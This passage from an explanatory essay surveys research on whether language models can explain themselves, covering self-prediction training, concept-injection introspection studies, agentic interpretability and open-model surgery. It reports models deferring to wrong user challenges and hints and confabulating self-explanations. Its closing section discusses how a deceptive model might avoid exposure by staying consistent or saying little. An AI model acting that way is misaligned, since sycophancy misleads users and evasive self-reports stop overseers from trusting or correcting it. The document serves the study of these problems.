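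Both models improved on new investigations, including ones with a very different kind of prompt, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training for the task. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which were not part of the training. In some of these, the user gave an opinion and the model then judged whether a person in a story had behaved badly. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still nearly always answered that removing the opinion would change nothing, although the probabilities behind its answers had become more informative.

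A model might predict itself well because it has some access to its own workings, or because it has learned how a model like it tends to behave. To find out which, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical questions about Qwen, then did the same with questions about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the improvement seems to come from learning the pattern of behaviour. Belinda Li and colleagues found that the same two models did predict themselves better, but only in the narrower setting of planted hints, and nobody yet knows why the results differ.

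Training the models to write out full explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave these explanations to five other models to read and measured whether the readers' predictions improved. The explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, which had already been predicting well and now relied on confident, specific statements that were often wrong. An explanation's score on this test therefore depends on how well the reader could predict without it.

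### Right predictions and wrong explanations

A correct prediction doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. Ptolemy's system put the earth at the centre of the planets' motions and still predicted where they would appear in the sky. Similarly, the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one small network all predicted its answers perfectly.

The renaming experiment shows that the names `max` and `min` caused Gemma's mistake, but several internal processes could produce that effect. Gemma might treat the names as a definition of the range and override the arithmetic, or it might recall the many similar functions in its training data in which `max` really is the upper limit. Both accounts predict that renaming the parameters will help. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not internal computation, so they don't need to choose between the two. Such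 an explanation is enough for preventing the mistake, but finding out which process Gemma used would require an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results.

A true explanation can also fail the test. One user asked Gemma to write a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote about the actor's secret charity work, apparently because it took "gave" to mean a donation. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity story. At the word "Crew", the NLA had described a 1960s television show, which is what *Gilligan's Island* was and may well be what the activation represented. Because the description didn't mention charity, the predictor treated the word as unimportant and lowered its estimate from 0.34 to 0.20, when it should have raised it. This error lowers the NLA's score, but the score can't show whether the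 description was false or was true but unhelpful for this prediction.

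## Asking the model about itself, and what conversation can correct

The predictor that misjudged the *Gilligan's Island* headline could read descriptions of Gemma's activations, but it could not ask Gemma how it had interpreted "gave". People who use a language model can ask it directly, and ask again if the answer is unclear. How much this helps depends on whether the model can answer accurately and whether either side notices when the other has misunderstood.

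### A model that teaches people about itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose turning such conversations into a research method. In agentic interpretability, the model talks with a user over many turns, works out what the user knows and finds confusing, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. It also takes the initiative, for example by clarifying something the user hasn't asked about. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which examine the model without its help.

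One of their imagined examples is a version of the chess program AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positions, the program would set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, and the player could ask about them.

To test whether a user has learned something about a model, they suggest having the user make predictions. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the model's output, and $f(x,y)=c$ the concept the user is trying to learn, such as whether the model would rate $y$ as a good answer to $x$. After the conversation, the user predicts $c$ for new examples, and the researchers compare these predictions with the model's actual ratings. A user who has learned that the model rates flowery language highly should do well. If researchers can't look up $c$, they can measure the user's success at a task instead, for example by checking whether a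 chess player's rating rises.

If the aim is instead to improve the model, researchers check whether $f(x, M'(x))$ is better on average than $f(x, M(x))$, where $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the changed one. For example, a model's output might state that it understands a developer's code poorly and needs the documentation. If its answers improve once she supplies the documentation, the advice was useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this comparison only measures improvement, which other methods might achieve more easily.

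The user's replies are part of the method, because they determine what the model explains next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and admit that it makes results hard to reproduce. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that two users who ask different questions may come away with different interpretations of the same model, and that it is hard to tell which part of a conversation caused the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest ending with a written summary, like the minutes of a meeting, which other people can criticise, but an accurate summary will include anything false that the model said.

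The criticism applies more to the conversations than to the tests. Teachers who explain fractions differently can still give their classes the same exam. Researchers could let each conversation take its own course and then ask every user to make predictions about the same new examples. They would also need a comparison group that saw similar examples without the conversation, since people might work out the pattern from the examples alone.

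Because studies with people are slow and expensive, Kim and colleagues would also use language models to play the user. This is risky for studying misunderstanding. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue, a simulated user may follow an explanation that would confuse a person.

### Knowing what one meant and knowing why one did it

Nora could correct Tom because she knew which Sam she had meant. People are less reliable authorities on why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left, but when asked about position, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. A shopper could say with authority which pair she meant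 and still be wrong about why she had chosen it.

The same may be true of a model. Kim and colleagues write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who can't teach the grammar of their own language. A model that handles long documents badly, for instance, may therefore fail to mention it.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one part of the computation estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post about the research, quotes Claude describing a different method, in which it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1. Schools teach addition this way, and Claude had presumably read many descriptions of it.

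Suppose a user asks a model like this how it did the sum. The model replies, "I added the ones, carried the 1, and then added the tens." The user has never heard the right-hand digits called "the ones", so he objects that there are no ones in 36 or 59. The model answers, "By 'the ones' I meant the 6 and the 9." The user then says, "So you got 15 and carried the 1," and the model agrees.

This is an ordinary third-position repair, like Nora's. The user now understands exactly what the model's words mean, but he has a detailed false belief about how it adds. If he asked more about carrying, the model would probably explain it well, and he would become more confident in that belief. To find the mistake, he needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the model's wrong answers to many sums. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, and a model that adds some other way might make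 different mistakes.

Conversation can also make a false explanation more convincing. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a scenario in which David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It answers that it chose somewhere with family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. David did say those things, but he can't tell whether they affected the recommendation or whether the assistant used them afterwards to justify it. He could find out by starting again without mentioning the child.

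Some models can correctly report what causes their decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors when making decisions. The models then reported those weights accurately, and the researchers used controls to prevent the models from inferring the weights from the questions. The models may have been recalling something stored in training rather than observing their decisions as they made them, but the reports would be equally useful to a user who wants to know the weights.

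### Inserting a concept and asking what the model notices

To test whether a model can report what is happening inside it, researchers need to know what is happening. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by adding a known concept to a model's activations. He recorded the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, added these numbers to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

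At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly, in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus 4.1 didn't start saying yes.

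A hit rate this low makes "yes" much more informative than "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of them and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" then settles the matter, but a "no" only lowers the probability of an injection from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5} \approx 44\%$$

Some denials were plainly wrong. After Lindsey injected "ocean", one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Successful answers could also include invented details. When a model describes an injected thought as feeling intrusive, the experiment doesn't show whether that part is true.

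Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, and also tested it after removing the internal direction that makes it refuse requests.

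| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
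| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different settings and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers. But in both of the later studies, models often detected an injection but couldn't identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time, regardless of which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. This resembles the listener who says "Huh?", except that the model also states its guess as fact.

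Removing refusal may have raised the detection rate because models learn in training to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller Qwen model usually denied injections even when its middle layers contained clear signs of them. After they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's "no" can therefore depend on its training and prompt as well as on what it can detect.

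Researchers dispute whether these results count as introspection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections shifted the tested model's answers to all yes-or-no questions, which entirely explained its apparent success. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias of this kind in Qwen, but some when the questions resembled the original one. At one setting, an injected Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so bias doesn't fully explain those reports at that setting. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

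Singh and colleagues tested another explanation, that models notice anything unusual rather than injections in particular. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When they added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened.

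They could not test Claude this way because outsiders have no access to its activations. Lindsey found, however, that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also reporting a word he had injected over it, so they don't simply mistake an injection for text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features. One group responds to the injection and suppresses the other, which otherwise promotes the answer "no". This is a real internal mechanism, but it may only detect that something is unusual. As Singh and colleagues point out, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activation values got too large could also be accurate.

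In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's reply to an unrelated question, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. Claude was apparently consulting something like a record of its earlier intentions, which a speaker needs in order to say "No, I meant the plumber." But Lindsey had altered that record, so the reason Claude gave was false.

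None of these experiments tested whether a model can identify the cause of an ordinary decision. A model that detects an injected concept one time in five may still be unable to say why it recommended a destination or how it added two numbers. The models that Karvonen and colleagues trained predicted their own behaviour no better than a different model with the same training could predict it.

### Asking for clarification and accepting correction

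In agentic interpretability, the model is supposed to notice when the user is confused. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared language models with people on three things that help keep a conversation on track: follow-up questions, acknowledgements and requests for clarification. The models simulated one side of existing conversations between people. GPT-3.5 asked 64% fewer follow-up questions than people on average, and in one set of conversations it asked for clarification 85% less often. It hardly ever asked for clarification at the points where people had.

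Those models are old, but the pattern also appeared in records of people using AI assistants. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) reports that the assistants were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and that early failures of this kind predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. Newer models may ask more often. When a model doesn't ask, the user has to notice any misunderstanding.

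Mathur and Desai describe how this can happen in a lesson. Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. The explanation is correct, but Kimi is confused about which term to isolate first, so repeating it doesn't help. A human tutor would probably have asked her what she thought was going wrong. The scenario is a composite, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

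The opposite failure is accepting a wrong correction. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten language models answer classification questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a related weakness in explanations. Researchers gave Claude a hard mathematical problem with an incorrect hint, and it wrote a convincing step-by-step argument for the wrong result. The hint came before the answer, so it wasn't a correction, but in both experiments the models followed the user instead of the evidence.

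A model can safely accept a user's correction when it has misread his words, because he knows what he meant. Accepting a correction does damage when it concerns the model's account of itself. If the user says, "You didn't carry the 1, you remembered the answer," and the model agrees, they have settled on a second false explanation. The user can test whether the model is just deferring to him by suggesting incompatible explanations in separate conversations. If the model accepts both, at least one of its answers is wrong, and its agreement is poor evidence for either.

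### Using one AI system to understand another

Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, recorded people using a chatbot to find out how another AI system worked. The 77 participants saw a simulation called Artemis, in which cats learn over many generations to dodge falling hot dogs. Sliders changed settings such as population size, and a reset button restored the defaults and restarted the simulation. Pythia, a chatbot based on GPT-4 with access to the simulation's source code, appeared next to Artemis. The researchers had built both systems, so they knew when a participant's explanation was wrong.

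In one session, a couple wondered whose side the AI was on and asked Pythia who it wanted to win. Pythia answered that it had no preferences and the aim was to watch AI-controlled cats get better at avoiding hot dogs. The wife read out the part about the cats and concluded that the AI "plays for cats". Pythia's answer was reasonable, but nothing in the conversation prompted Pythia to correct her interpretation.

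Two other participants, Zoe and Ali, came to believe that the reset button locked in the slider settings. They pressed it, quickly moved the sliders back to the values they wanted, and watched the score. In other sessions, people moved the mouse or pressed arrow keys to instruct the cats, and took what happened next as evidence that the cats were learning from them. Like the students who found meaning in random answers, they could fit whatever they saw to their theory. Pythia could have corrected them, but it responded only when someone typed a message.

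Pythia did help when it asked a question of its own. After explaining mutation to two participants, Dan and Wes, it asked whether they understood its role. Dan laughed and wondered whether they dared say so. They decided they understood "to some extent" and asked for more detail. The question got them to admit that they hadn't fully understood, though it might not have exposed a mistake they were unaware of. To catch Zoe and Ali's mistake, Pythia would have had to ask them what they thought the reset button did.

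Klowait and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate recurring patterns and did not count how many participants reached a correct explanation. They also argue that research on how people make sense of a system should not privilege the designers' knowledge. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe what people do, but the source code still determines what the reset button does.

### Questioning a model while changing its activations

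Kim and colleagues propose an outside check on the conversation, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would talk to a model while switching off some of its connections or strengthening some of its activations, and ask it to explain what changed. They compare this to awake brain surgery, in which the patient talks so that the surgeon can find out what each area does before cutting.

Suppose a model's advice is unusually stern, and its explanation is that the user mentioned a contract. A researcher turns down the feature labelled "detects legal text" and asks the question again. If the advice is just as stern, either the explanation or the label is wrong. She can test the explanation without relying on the label by deleting the mention of the contract from the prompt. If the advice stays stern, the contract wasn't the cause. She can then tell the model what she found and ask for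 another explanation, which she can test in the same way.

Lindsey's experiments are a simple version of this. When a model denied having an injected thought and then mentioned a calm ocean, he knew it was wrong because he had injected the ocean concept himself. The later studies suggest that in a longer conversation, researchers should sometimes say they have changed something when they haven't, and sometimes make the change in the prompt instead, as controls. They should also ask unrelated questions, in case the intervention makes the model agree with everything. Strong injections often produced garbled text, so an intervention can also damage the model's ability to report on itself.

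All this assumes the model is trying to help. Kim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, and saw this as a good time to learn from them. They accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that successfully deceives people, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as looking for hidden goals. They still think surgery could expose a deceptive model, because it would have to keep its statements consistent with what the researchers could see inside it.

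The comparison works only if researchers can read the physical evidence. They often have nothing better than a feature label or an NLA description, and either may be wrong. Contradictions are also weak evidence of deceit, because a cooperative model that makes up explanations will contradict itself too. And a deceptive model can avoid contradictions by saying very little. A model that answers every question about its reasons with "I don't know" may be hiding something, but many honest models would have to give the same answer.
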